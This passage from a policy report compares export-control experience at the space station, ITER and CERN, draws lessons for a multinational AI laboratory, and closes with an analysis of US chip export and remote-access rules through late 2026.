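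The State Department did not grant the exemption in time. ESA reluctantly signed a TAA with NASA's contractor so that the technical discussions could go ahead. The State Department also promised guidance on the restrictive conditions. NASA told the committee that this solved the immediate problem but not the wider one. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *NASA's International Space Station Program* (April 2008) still listed export controls among the program's main challenges.

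The ATV had already docked, on its first attempt, on April 3, 2008, according to *Statement of William H. Gerstenmaier* (2008).

This is the best evidence from the three precedents that export rules can harm safety work, even between close allies. An official safety review warned of the risk, and NASA's managers agreed, but nobody pointed to an accident or a near miss. When SpaceNews asked NASA for a specific example of material harm, an ITAR specialist replied that missing signatures could "potentially" affect schedules. Farand knew of no major delivery that ESA's resistance to TAAs had substantially held up. The documented effects are months of delay on paperwork, extra training and less help from the people who knew the equipment best. The successful docking does not prove the task force wrong, because it was concerned with how the partners would handle a failure near the station.

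### Paying Russia

In 2007 Russia was not on ITAR's list of countries to which the United States generally refuses arms exports, so the Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000 did more to limit cooperation. The act aimed to stop foreign governments and companies, particularly Russian ones, from helping Iran obtain missiles and weapons of mass destruction. The Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008) says the act banned US payments to Russia in connection with the station unless the president determined that Russia was taking steps to prevent such help.

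The law was meant to pressure Russia, but NASA needed Russian spacecraft. NASA planned to retire the Space Shuttle in 2010 and would then have no way of its own to carry astronauts. Congress had already exempted NASA's payments to Russia until the end of 2011. NASA asked for more time in April 2008, and Congress extended the exemption that September to July 2016, then in January 2013 to the end of 2020. After the last Shuttle flight in 2011, only Russia's Soyuz carried crews to the station until SpaceX, an American company, began flying astronauts in 2020.

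Congress therefore kept the ban in the statute but repeatedly exempted the space station, the largest joint project it affected. The exemptions did not depend on Russia changing its behavior toward Iran. They show that governments will allow cooperation with a rival when they have no good alternative, and the station gave the United States an unusually strong reason to do so.

Relations then became much worse. In March 2021 the United States added Russia to the ITAR list of generally prohibited destinations, though it could still license government space cooperation case by case. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, ESA abandoned a joint Mars mission with Russia, but the station partnership continued. In July 2022 NASA and the Russian space agency Roscosmos agreed to exchange seats on their spacecraft, so that each ship would normally carry at least one person trained to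 operate its side's part of the station. Neither agency pays the other for these seats, which avoids the payment problem.

The exchanges were still running in 2026. A Russian cosmonaut flew to the station on a SpaceX capsule that February, joining an American who had arrived on a Soyuz. Russia has committed to the station until 2028, and the other partners plan to operate it until 2030. The station partners could not separate as easily as CERN and Russia had, because the Russian segment provides much of the propulsion that keeps the station in orbit and the American segment provides most of the station's electricity.

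### China and the Wolf Amendment

China has never been a station partner. The 1998 agreement requires all the partners to approve any proposal by an outside country to use one of the station's laboratories. American law treated China more strictly than Russia. In 2007, China was on ITAR's list of prohibited destinations, and NASA's exemptions did not apply to it. According to Geisz, a law from 2000 already required NASA to certify some activities with Chinese organizations to Congress.

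In April 2011 Congress went further with the Wolf Amendment, named after Representative Frank Wolf, who chaired the House subcommittee that funded NASA. The amendment bars NASA from using its funds to work bilaterally with the Chinese government or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorizes it. Because it restricts spending, it can stop a project that involves no controlled technology. Congress has renewed it in annual spending laws since then. Later versions also let NASA proceed if it certifies to Congress in advance, after consulting the FBI, that the work poses no risk of transferring technology or data with security or economic implications. NASA must also certify that the work will not knowingly involve officials the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations.

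The amendment does not ban multilateral work or contact with every Chinese citizen, but officials have sometimes applied it too broadly. In 2013 NASA staff rejected Chinese scientists who wanted to attend a conference on planets outside the solar system at a NASA center in California. Wolf himself wrote to NASA that the law did not require this, and the agency reversed the decision.

Chinese work still reached the station through the Alpha Magnetic Spectrometer (AMS-02), a detector that studies cosmic rays and looks for signs of antimatter and dark matter. Chinese institutes built its large permanent magnet, originally for an earlier version that flew on the Shuttle in 1998, and contributed to other parts. An international team assembled AMS-02 at CERN, and the Shuttle carried it to the station in May 2011, a month after the Wolf Amendment became law.

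It helped that the project was a multilateral collaboration led by Samuel Ting, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that NASA's agreement was with the US Department of Energy, not with China. But AMS-02 is a limited test of the amendment. The detector had arrived in Florida in 2010, so it does not show that NASA could have started a similar project a year later. AMS-02 is also a poor test of export controls, because the Chinese magnet was coming into the United States. Sending an American spacecraft component to Beijing would have been much harder.

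Lunar samples later tested the amendment. China's Chang'e-5 mission brought rock and soil back from the Moon in December 2020. In late 2023 NASA certified to Congress that it intended to let NASA-funded researchers apply to study them. In April 2025 China's space agency approved loans to institutions in several countries, including Brown and Stony Brook universities in the United States. Again, the material came from China, and the Americans did not have to send controlled technology in return.

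In early 2021, NASA and China's space agency also exchanged data on the orbits of their Mars spacecraft to reduce the risk of a collision. They could do this without revealing how either side had built its spacecraft. The ATV controllers had a harder problem, because explaining why a ship had failed could require them to discuss its design.

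## How does ITER share fusion technology and patents among rival states?

China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building ITER, a fusion experiment in southern France. It is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse and release energy. Unlike the space station partnership, ITER includes both Russia and China. Its members also agreed in advance, and in detail, on who may use the project's inventions.

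The seven members signed the ITER agreement in Paris on November 21, 2006. Its text appears in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006). The agreement created the ITER Organization, an international body with its own staff, to build and run the machine. A Council of the members' representatives oversees it and must be unanimous on the most important decisions, such as the total budget, changes to the cost shares and new members. Europe pays almost half the cost, and the other six split the rest equally, according to the KSE Institute's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor* (2025). A briefing for the European Parliament (EPRS, 2026) puts the cost of construction at €18 billion to €22 billion.

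### Components instead of cash

Members can contribute money, staff or finished components, but mostly contribute components. Each member has a "Domestic Agency" that orders parts from companies and institutes, usually in the member's own territory. This keeps most of the spending at home and gives each member's industry experience in making difficult components. For example, Russia set up a plant in Glazov to supply ITER that can produce 30 tonnes of superconductors a year, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*.

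Manufacturers in rival states need to know exactly where their ITER parts meet, but they do not have to teach one another how to make them. The tokamak's vacuum vessel is built in sectors, and Europe delivered its last one in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Russia makes some of the vessel's ports, the openings through which equipment reaches the plasma. A sixth module with Russian-made port sections was due for installation by the end of 2026, according to Dexter's *«Искусственное Солнце» получит новый модуль с российскими деталями* (2026).

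This arrangement raises more export questions because no single permission covers the whole machine. A Chinese component leaves for France under Chinese export law, and an American one under American law. Drawings and specifications may also have to go from France to the manufacturers.

### Who owns an invention and who may use it

The space station agreement determines which country's patent law applies to an invention. ITER's annex on information and intellectual property goes further and deals with ownership and use. It distinguishes two kinds of intellectual property (IP):

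- Background IP is what a party developed before the agreement took effect or outside its scope.
- Generated IP is what a member, its contractors or the ITER Organization produces while carrying out the agreement.

Both can include know-how and trade secrets, if the owner has documented them and kept them confidential.

Background IP stays with its owner. A supplier can also own the IP it generates, and the ITER Organization owns what its staff invent, including staff on loan from the members. If two members create something together and their contributions cannot be separated, they own it jointly.

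In return, owners have to let the other members use their IP. They do this through IP licenses, which are separate from the export licenses that governments grant. What a member or its supplier owes the others depends on the kind of IP and the intended use:

| Use | Generated IP | Background IP, not confidential | Background IP, confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and running ITER | Free license | Free license | Free license for the ITER Organization only |
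| Publicly funded fusion research | Free license for all members | Free license for all members | Best efforts to sell a license or the finished item |
| Commercial fusion | License on terms as good as other customers get | Best efforts to sell the component or a license on such terms | Best efforts to sell the component or a license on such terms |
| Anything else | Encouragement to make a deal | Encouragement to make a deal | Encouragement to make a deal |

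The duties on background IP apply only if a supplier has built it into something for ITER. For research use, the duties also require that others need the IP to build, run or repair the machine, or that the Council has decided in advance that it is necessary. The owner cannot revoke a free license. The owner can charge for a commercial license to generated IP, but can revoke that license only if the user breaks the contract.

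Suppliers must clearly mark any confidential information they give the ITER Organization and hand it over under a confidentiality arrangement. The Organization may use it only to build, operate, maintain and repair ITER, and must pay compensation if it misuses the information.

The annex protects secrets a company already had much better than those it develops during ITER work. The free research license covers the newer know-how even if it is secret, so suppliers have good reason to establish what they knew beforehand. According to ITER's *Intellectual property*, contractors declare their background IP during contracting. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a database of these declarations, generated IP and licenses, which specialists from the members' agencies discuss at yearly meetings. The article gives no figures for how many licenses the members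 have granted.

### A better magnet joint

Superconducting magnets need joints where lengths of cable meet, and a poor joint wastes energy as heat. Suppose a Chinese company invents a better joint while working on an ITER contract. The joint is generated IP, and Chinese law decides whether the company or the state owns it. The owner can seek patents in every country. China must tell the other members and the ITER Organization about any patent it seeks. If China chooses not to seek one in India, the ITER Organization may do so.

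Several kinds of user might want the joint:

- The ITER Organization can use it in the tokamak without paying.
- A publicly funded American laboratory can use it in its own fusion experiment, also without paying. The United States receives the license and passes it on to the laboratory. The license survives even if China leaves ITER.
- An American company that wants to sell fusion power may have to pay. China must offer the United States terms at least as good as it offers anyone else, and the United States can then sublicense the company.
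- A manufacturer of hospital scanners, which also contain superconducting magnets, has to negotiate. The agreement only encourages China's side to make a deal.
- A company from outside the seven members depends on licensing rules that the Council must adopt unanimously.

Suppose the joint works well only with a secret soldering method that the Chinese company developed years before ITER. The ITER Organization can use the method to maintain the tokamak, but the American laboratory has no right to the instructions. China only has to use its best efforts to get the laboratory a paid license or a supply of finished joints. Without the method, the laboratory's free license to the joint may be worth little.

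### Peaceful uses and export licenses

Article 20 of the agreement requires the members to use any material, equipment or technology from the project only for peaceful purposes. They may not pass it to anyone who would use it for nuclear weapons or any other non-peaceful purpose. This matters partly because ITER will use tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that also increases the power of nuclear weapons. But the article does not provide for inspectors. It requires the Council to establish a policy and the members to consult one another. The Council can also decide unanimously to propose ITER technology for international export control lists.

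Under Article 20, the agreement also does not require a member to transfer goods or technology contrary to its own export laws. In the magnet joint example, China could refuse to let the unpublished drawings leave the country. The American laboratory would still have its IP license, but it would have to work from the published patent.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory managed the US contribution to ITER for the Department of Energy. Its *ITER Export Control Awareness Information* (2012) explains how American export rules applied to the project. Most of the work came under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Some could instead come under the Energy Department, which controls transfers of nuclear technology, or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses exports of nuclear equipment and materials. Published designs needed no permission, but refinements to them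 and manufacturing know-how could be controlled.

On October 17, 2007, the project office asked BIS to classify a system that recovers unused fuel from the tokamak's exhaust. BIS replied two days later that the equipment and its technology were EAR99, so most exports of them would need no license.

For technology that did need permission, the American national laboratories obtained licenses covering transfers to the ITER Organization, its partners and their technical representatives. These licenses were more practical than some of the space station agreements, which covered staff in only three European countries. However, some of ITER's technical representatives belonged to institutions that BIS treated as a concern, and exports to them had additional requirements. Oak Ridge advised companies to contact BIS before any transaction involving an export to ITER. Its guidance mentions no refusals,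 but a guide for suppliers would be unlikely to record them.

### Leaving the project

The United States has already left ITER once. Congress stopped funding the American part in 1998, when ITER was still a design project, mainly because of its cost and doubts about whether it would work. Export controls did not cause the exit, but the exit showed that a partner could lose interest before construction began. The other partners produced a cheaper design, and President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would rejoin.

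The 2006 agreement made leaving much harder. No member could give notice during the first ten years, and the EU, as host, cannot withdraw at all. A member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction and, if the machine is already operating, its share of decommissioning. All existing IP licenses continue.

The ITER agreement has no procedure for expelling a member. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the White House announced in June 2022 that it would "wind down" federally funded research with institutions affiliated with the Russian government. But the White House lacked the authority to end Russia's part in ITER, as Ambrose reported for the American Physical Society. In *Russia's involvement in ITER* (May 2025), Teodorescu Måwe, a Swedish member of the European Parliament, complained that the other members could not exclude Russia without endangering the whole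 project. Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, confirmed that a member can leave only by its own choice. The other members could not add an expulsion clause on their own, because Russia would have to ratify the amendment.

This is the main legal difference from CERN, whose Council voted to end its agreement with Russia. The main practical difference is that ITER depends on Russia for some of its large components, which would take years to replace.

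### Russian deliveries since 2022

One of these components is a ring-shaped magnet, nine meters wide and weighing 200 tonnes, that Russia built in St. Petersburg. The magnet was due to leave for France in May 2022, but EU sanctions barred Russian ships from European ports, according to the 2022 news report *Despite conflict Russia sends France giant magnet for nuclear fusion project*. It left on November 1, Euronews reported in *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022). A Russian scientist on the project said the tokamak would not work without the magnet.

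This delay of roughly half a year is the best-documented case of sanctions holding up an ITER component. A restriction on ships caused it, rather than a decision about fusion technology. Research Professional News' *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war* describes ITER as exempt, but the delay shows the exemption did not cover every step of a delivery.

"Exempt" is also too strong a word for exports from the EU to Russia. *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014*, as it stood in October 2022, banned sending Russia any dual-use goods or technology, meaning civilian items with possible military uses. It also banned a list of other items that might help Russia's military or technological development. National authorities could still approve individual exports for several purposes, including "civil nuclear cooperation, in particular in the field of research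 and development". This route suits ITER, but exporters still need a licence for the banned items.

A German company that wanted to send a controlled measuring instrument to a Russian institute testing an ITER part had to apply to the German authorities, who could approve the export only for a non-military use and user. They had to refuse most exports for Russia's energy sector, but the regulation did not count civil nuclear activities as part of that sector. If the institute was on the regulation's list of restricted entities, however, the authorities could approve the export only to address an urgent threat to health, safety or the environment, or under a contract from before the invasion if the company had applied by May 1, 2022.

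Russia's wider nuclear industry has also largely escaped EU sanctions because Europe depends on it for fuel and related services, according to MLex's *Russia's nuclear industry remains the EU's sanctions exception*. ITER therefore benefits from a broader political choice that a project in another field could not count on.

ITER and Russia grew closer in 2026. On June 4, ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute to exchange scientific information, conduct joint research and train young scientists (ITER, 2026). Mikhail Kovalchuk, who had welcomed his physicists' return from CERN, signed for the institute. In July, Russia's science minister visited the construction site and saw where engineers were integrating Russian equipment for heating the plasma and testing components (ITER, 2026).

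European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026) argues that ITER gives Russian institutions access to technology with possible military uses, and that the organization's legal immunities weaken oversight of sanctions. Russia has gained industrial capacity, including a plant in Glazov that it built to supply its own share of the parts, but the plant is not evidence that Russia has diverted other members' technology to weapons. Article 20 provides for no inspections, so the agreement offers little means of finding out whether it has.

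### When fusion becomes a business

ITER's members agreed to share their inventions in 2006, when commercial fusion was still decades away. Owners lost few sales by granting free research licenses, because nobody had a fusion power plant to sell. The members were still more cautious about commercial use. They promised to license generated IP for a price, but only to make their best efforts to license background IP.

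EPRS expects ITER to be ready to run on deuterium and tritium, the fuel for its main experiments, by 2039. Private companies such as Commonwealth Fusion Systems in Massachusetts hope to sell fusion power before then. The annex obliges a company to share technology it develops outside ITER only if that technology goes into an ITER part. A company with a valuable new magnet may therefore prefer to supply an older design, or not to supply the project at all.

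Governments are also competing to commercialize fusion. ITER's *A key strategic technology for Europe* reports that Jørgensen, visiting ITER in September 2026, said he wanted the EU to be first. That goal is hard to reconcile with generous sharing among seven members, so the 2006 terms are weak evidence that rivals would agree to the same today.

The members will soon have to negotiate again. The agreement took effect in 2007 for 35 years and reserves the last five for shutting the machine down, unless France agrees to a shorter period. The shutdown would so begin in 2037, before the main experiments. The Council can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but it must decide unanimously by 2036, so Russia, China and the United States could each veto an extension.

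## Do these precedents carry over to AI?

CERN, the space station and ITER show that rivals can do research together under export controls. They differ in what the partners shared and what happened when relations got worse.

| | CERN with Soviet and Russian physicists | Space station | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Beam equipment, experiments, results and training | Working modules, and data for connecting and operating them safely | Finished components and licenses to inventions |
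| Kept back | A laser and similar equipment that the United States blocked | Some design and manufacturing data, and contractors' help unless the State Department approved it | Most secret know-how from before the project |
| Who granted permission | European governments and the US Commerce Department | Mainly the US State and Commerce Departments | Each supplier's own government |
| Who was excluded | Russia and Belarus, after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine | China | None of the seven members |
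| What broke or saved the cooperation | Member states voted to end it | The partners needed each other's hardware, and Congress exempted payments to Russia | Members cannot expel one another, and Russian parts would take years to replace |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) argues that all three are poor models for AI because they were mainly scientific and had no significant military uses. That overstates the contrast, since American officials blocked CERN's laser, at first vetoed Serpukhov's computers, and treated Europe's cargo ship as a defense article. But Belfield is right that the most capable AI models matter much more to national security than a particle separator does.

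### Parts without designs

The best-supported pattern is that partners exchanged finished parts but kept the designs to themselves, as at ITER and on the space station. CERN is the exception, since the deal there included training Soviet engineers.

Some AI safety work can follow this pattern. A laboratory can run a shared benchmark on its own model and send its partners only the scores. Sharing model weights is different because one copy is enough to make any number of others, whereas Russia's magnet did not give ITER the means to make more magnets. Export controls on hardware work reasonably well when the item is material and traceable, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes, but weights are neither.

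Belfield replies that this is true of the trained model but not of training, which takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy. Governments could therefore monitor training much as they monitor uranium enrichment. Monitoring would help them control who builds the next model but would not recover weights that have already leaked.

Another reply is to keep the weights in a few data centers, which Scher and Thiergart discuss as a way to monitor how people use a model. Foreign researchers could then work on the model there or through an interface. But Scher and Thiergart warn that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years.

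Keeping the design secret also hurts safety, as it did with Europe's cargo ship. An evaluator who can only send questions to a model may discover that it deceives users but be unable to find out why.

### Treaties and exceptions

None of the three projects' treaties overrode national export laws. At most, they gave licensing officials an agreed purpose to consider. An AI safety treaty could do the same by listing the tests and data partners intend to exchange. But the station agreement was weakest on exchanges between companies, and companies hold the strongest AI models.

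Exceptions for a single project achieved more. Congress repeatedly granted exemptions because NASA needed Russian spacecraft, and a British prime minister secured the computer sale to Serpukhov by appealing for it. NASA's contractors did not get an exemption in time for the cargo ship's first flight, despite an official safety warning. Dependence and political pressure seem to have influenced these decisions more than safety did.

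Allies have some leverage of this kind in AI. Belfield points out that the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. But China's safety researchers have nothing that the United States needs as badly as it needed a way to reach the station.

### Exclusion by membership

Proposals for an AI laboratory rely heavily on membership rules, which are easy to copy but would protect less than they did in physics. When Russian institutes lost their place at CERN, their physicists kept what they had learned but lost access to the collider. A country that left an AI project with a copy of the weights would still have the model. ITER's licenses continue after a member withdraws, which is reasonable for a magnet patent but could give a departing rival permanent use of a powerful model.

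### Companies, sensitive findings and speed

Governments and international organizations owned the main facilities in all three precedents, but the best AI models belong to competing companies, whose methods are mostly secret. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) notes that leading AI developers rely on trade secrets more than patents. This makes ITER's intellectual property rules less useful than they look, because they give other members little claim on a supplier's older secrets, which would make up much of what an AI company could contribute.

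One answer is to pay the companies. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that governments hire one or more companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project, not the companies, would own the resulting models.

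*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* instead favors leaving development to companies and encouraging people in many countries to buy shares in them. It presents this as more practical than a CERN-style project, especially if AGI is near. But owning shares in a company does not give investors access to its models. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, discussed in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), applied to any foreign person, so owning Anthropic shares would not have exempted a foreign investor.

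CERN's practice of publishing everything would not suit some AI safety research. A technique that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, and research on defending computers can help people attack them.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes dealing with this by sorting research by risk. Universities and companies across Europe could join the less sensitive programs, while in-house teams would handle the rest with very little outside collaboration. This seems workable, but it would close off some of the safety research that most needs outside scrutiny.

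The precedents were also slow to set up. CERN's agreement with the Soviet Union took three years to negotiate. Open-weight models catch up with leading models within about a year, so if a license to study a leading model took as long as that agreement, anyone might be able to download a comparable model before the license arrived.

The American licenses that covered ITER's staff and partners as a group offer a partial solution. An AI license could similarly name the institutes and the kinds of tests in advance, then apply to each new model. But BIS could still impose a new requirement by letter.

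### Proposals for a multinational laboratory

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ in who would take part and what the laboratory would do. Most of the detailed ones aim to build leading AI models, which takes far more chips than studying their safety and creates weights that governments will want to guard. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) criticizes the comparison with CERN, arguing that people will use AGI mainly for commerce, not science. It proposes Intelsat, which countries founded to own a global satellite network, as a better model.

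Four proposals give at least partial answers about chips, weights and membership:

| Proposal | Where the chips would be | Who would hold the weights | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | A central facility and several computing hubs in Europe | The laboratory, which would publish some models, license riskier ones to approved firms and keep the most dangerous | European states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada as full members; others for less sensitive work |
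| Abecassis and colleagues | Mainly in member states, perhaps with rented computing at first | The founders would decide | Countries with strong AI skills, but not the United States or China |
| Belfield | The United States | The project, with possible transfers to licensed organizations in allied countries | The United States, its allies and companies |
| Forethought | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | Nine founding states, each with an encrypted part | Other states could join later, including China |

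Europe would still depend on the United States even if it hosted the chips. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. They want a partnership that Washington cannot cut off, but acknowledge in their notes that their plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it from American companies.

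On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative, with the European Commission. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is over €1 billion and that work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027. Petropoulos and colleagues estimated that their laboratory would need €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. Paperjam's *IA* reports that the seven countries have not yet agreed what each will contribute.

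Some European researchers want a more permanent institution. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* summarizes a call by Morten Irgens and Holger Hoos, a co-author of the *Blueprint*, for a publicly governed center with its own treaty. A treaty could give such a center stability, but CERN's treaty did not exempt its equipment from export controls.

Forethought has the most elaborate plan for the weights. If the technology allows it, two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, and every founder's leaders could shut down the data centers. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters. Releasing a model's weights would require two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block a release but not order one alone.

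Belfield would let users in allied countries query the model from abroad, or send the weights to licensed organizations there and monitor them. Belfield compares this to supplying nuclear power stations with low-enriched uranium. But stolen weights would be harder to detect than stolen uranium, because copying a file leaves the original in place and inspectors would find nothing missing.

### Who could enter, and under whose law

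The proposals cover which countries could join in more detail than which people could work there. Petropoulos and colleagues would require security clearances for access to sensitive programs and turn away companies with worrying ties to untrusted governments, even those from member states. Belfield expects American security agencies to protect the site and notes that many government facilities employ only citizens. That rule would keep out the allied researchers the project wants to recruit, but Belfield does not say whether it would apply.

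Neither Abecassis and colleagues nor Forethought set a rule on staff nationality. This is a serious gap in the *Blueprint*, which aims to attract leading researchers from around the world. The *Blueprint* counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as being from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That count could include a Chinese citizen working in Toronto on a temporary visa. If the laboratory gave this person controlled American technology, US law would treat the transfer as a reexport to China.

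Export law gets even less attention. Under Belfield's plan, American law would clearly apply, because the chips and weights would start out in the United States. Every transfer of weights to an allied country would be an export, so the project would need licenses or an exception written for it. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up their laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body. European export law would apply to what left the laboratory, while American chips inside it would remain subject to the EAR.

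Neither Abecassis and colleagues nor Forethought specifies whose export law would govern their projects. Forethought's draft treaty would let every member buy advanced chips, and it invites China to join. If China joined, the United States could keep that promise only by licensing the sales or changing its chip controls.

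## What do the chip controls allow a joint project to do?

The laboratories in these proposals would own their chips, but a smaller project can rent chips in somebody else's data center. Since 2022, the United States has required a license to send an advanced AI chip to China, but it generally did not require one to let a Chinese customer use the same chip over the internet until November 19, 2026. The rule that took effect that day applies only above a certain amount of computing power, and most safety research needs far less.

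### Four years of changing rules

BIS released its first controls on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022. They depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia, the leading designer, slowed that connection and sold the modified chips in China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by relying on total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

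Since November 2023, whether a chip export needs a license has depended on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chip is going. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that an exporter needs a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Country Group D:5 or Macau, even if the chip is going somewhere else. For example, an American company would need a license to send a single H100 to the Malaysian campus of Xiamen University, which is based in China.

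In December 2024, BIS added controls on the fast memory that AI chips use (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024). Nvidia had designed the H20, with a TPP of only about 2,400, to stay within the 2023 limits, but the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). After a summit with Xi Jinping that year, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the much faster H200.

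### What a Chinese partner can buy

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that promise into effect on January 15. BIS now decides case by case whether to license chips for China if they have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, as do AMD's MI325X and slower chips such as the H100, if they were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not qualify. Faster chips face a "presumption of denial", meaning BIS will normally refuse a license.

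The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The sale must not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them, and China and Macau together may receive at most half as much of a product as American customers have.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its remote users. Military users and parties on the Entity List may neither buy the chips nor use them remotely.
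- The exporter must give BIS a list of the remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia and six other places.

The more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States. A Chinese company's subsidiary in London still faces a presumption of denial for an H200 that its parent in Beijing might be allowed to buy. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and importers pay a 25 percent US tariff on them.

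Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the license records in November, as it announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips. The approvals included 150,000 chips for the internet company Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, another internet company.

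China also restricts these imports, because it wants to depend less on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Chinese companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She did not say why, or whether shipments would resume.

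The license conditions can also affect foreign partners who never buy a chip. Suppose researchers in Boston and Beijing rent licensed H200s from a Chinese cloud company to train sparse autoencoders, small networks that help researchers pick out concepts inside a larger model. The January rule bars the cloud company and its customers from passing weights trained on those chips to users not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Because sparse autoencoders have weights, the condition, read literally, could stop the team from publishing them. That would be a serious problem for a field that relies on sharing such tools.

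### The November rule on remote access

BIS decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule narrows BIS's position considerably but does not reverse it.

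The rule is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It generally uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence", because a recent executive order replaced the term. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an ordinary AI chip such as the H100, and the rule is not limited to superintelligent systems. In an unusual step, BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

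The rule still regulates the movement of chips, not remote access to them. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the center will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. BIS decides these applications case by case. If a data center starts serving such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs the license. Mixing American chips with foreign equipment does not avoid the license requirement, because the EAR's usual allowance for small shares of American content does not apply.

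Morrison Foerster explains that operators must add up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads as one system. A cloud company cannot stay below the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work between two connected sites.

Data centers that already exceeded the limit must obtain a license, not just apply for one, within 90 days (by February 17, 2027) if they want to continue. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, so the details may change.

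The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media, but BIS gives no similar exemption for research. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, can therefore rent any number of chips in London to recommend videos, but using the same chips to test a model for deception would count toward the limit.

The rule doesn't seem to cover chips in the United States. It refers to data centers "wherever located", but requires licenses only for exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. If the Beijing researcher logs in to a cluster in Boston, the chips stay in the United States. This makes an American data center a good place for joint work with China, at least under the chip rules.

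### Do universities count?

The safer reading of the November rule is that its limits on renting apply to Tsinghua University in Beijing just as they do to Alibaba. BIS's summary of the rule refers to "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, which could be read to exempt universities, but its more detailed explanation refers to an "entity", as do the January rule and the guidance on buyers' headquarters. A university or a public research institute is an entity in the ordinary sense of the word. A data center's lawyers will probably read the rule this way until BIS says otherwise.

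Whether a researcher's use of a cluster adds to the total depends on where their organization has its headquarters, not on their nationality. A Chinese citizen working for a British university can use its cluster without adding to the total, as long as the work is for that university. This is simpler than the deemed export rules, under which the researcher's nationality matters.

An international center would be harder to classify. A laboratory with its own legal identity and headquarters in Geneva would not be headquartered in China, even if China joined it. But the rule also covers indirect access, and BIS expects data centers to investigate whether anyone in a D:5 country owns or controls a customer. The rule could cover a Chinese institute that used the laboratory for its own projects, even if it did not cover the laboratory itself.

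### How much computing the limit allows

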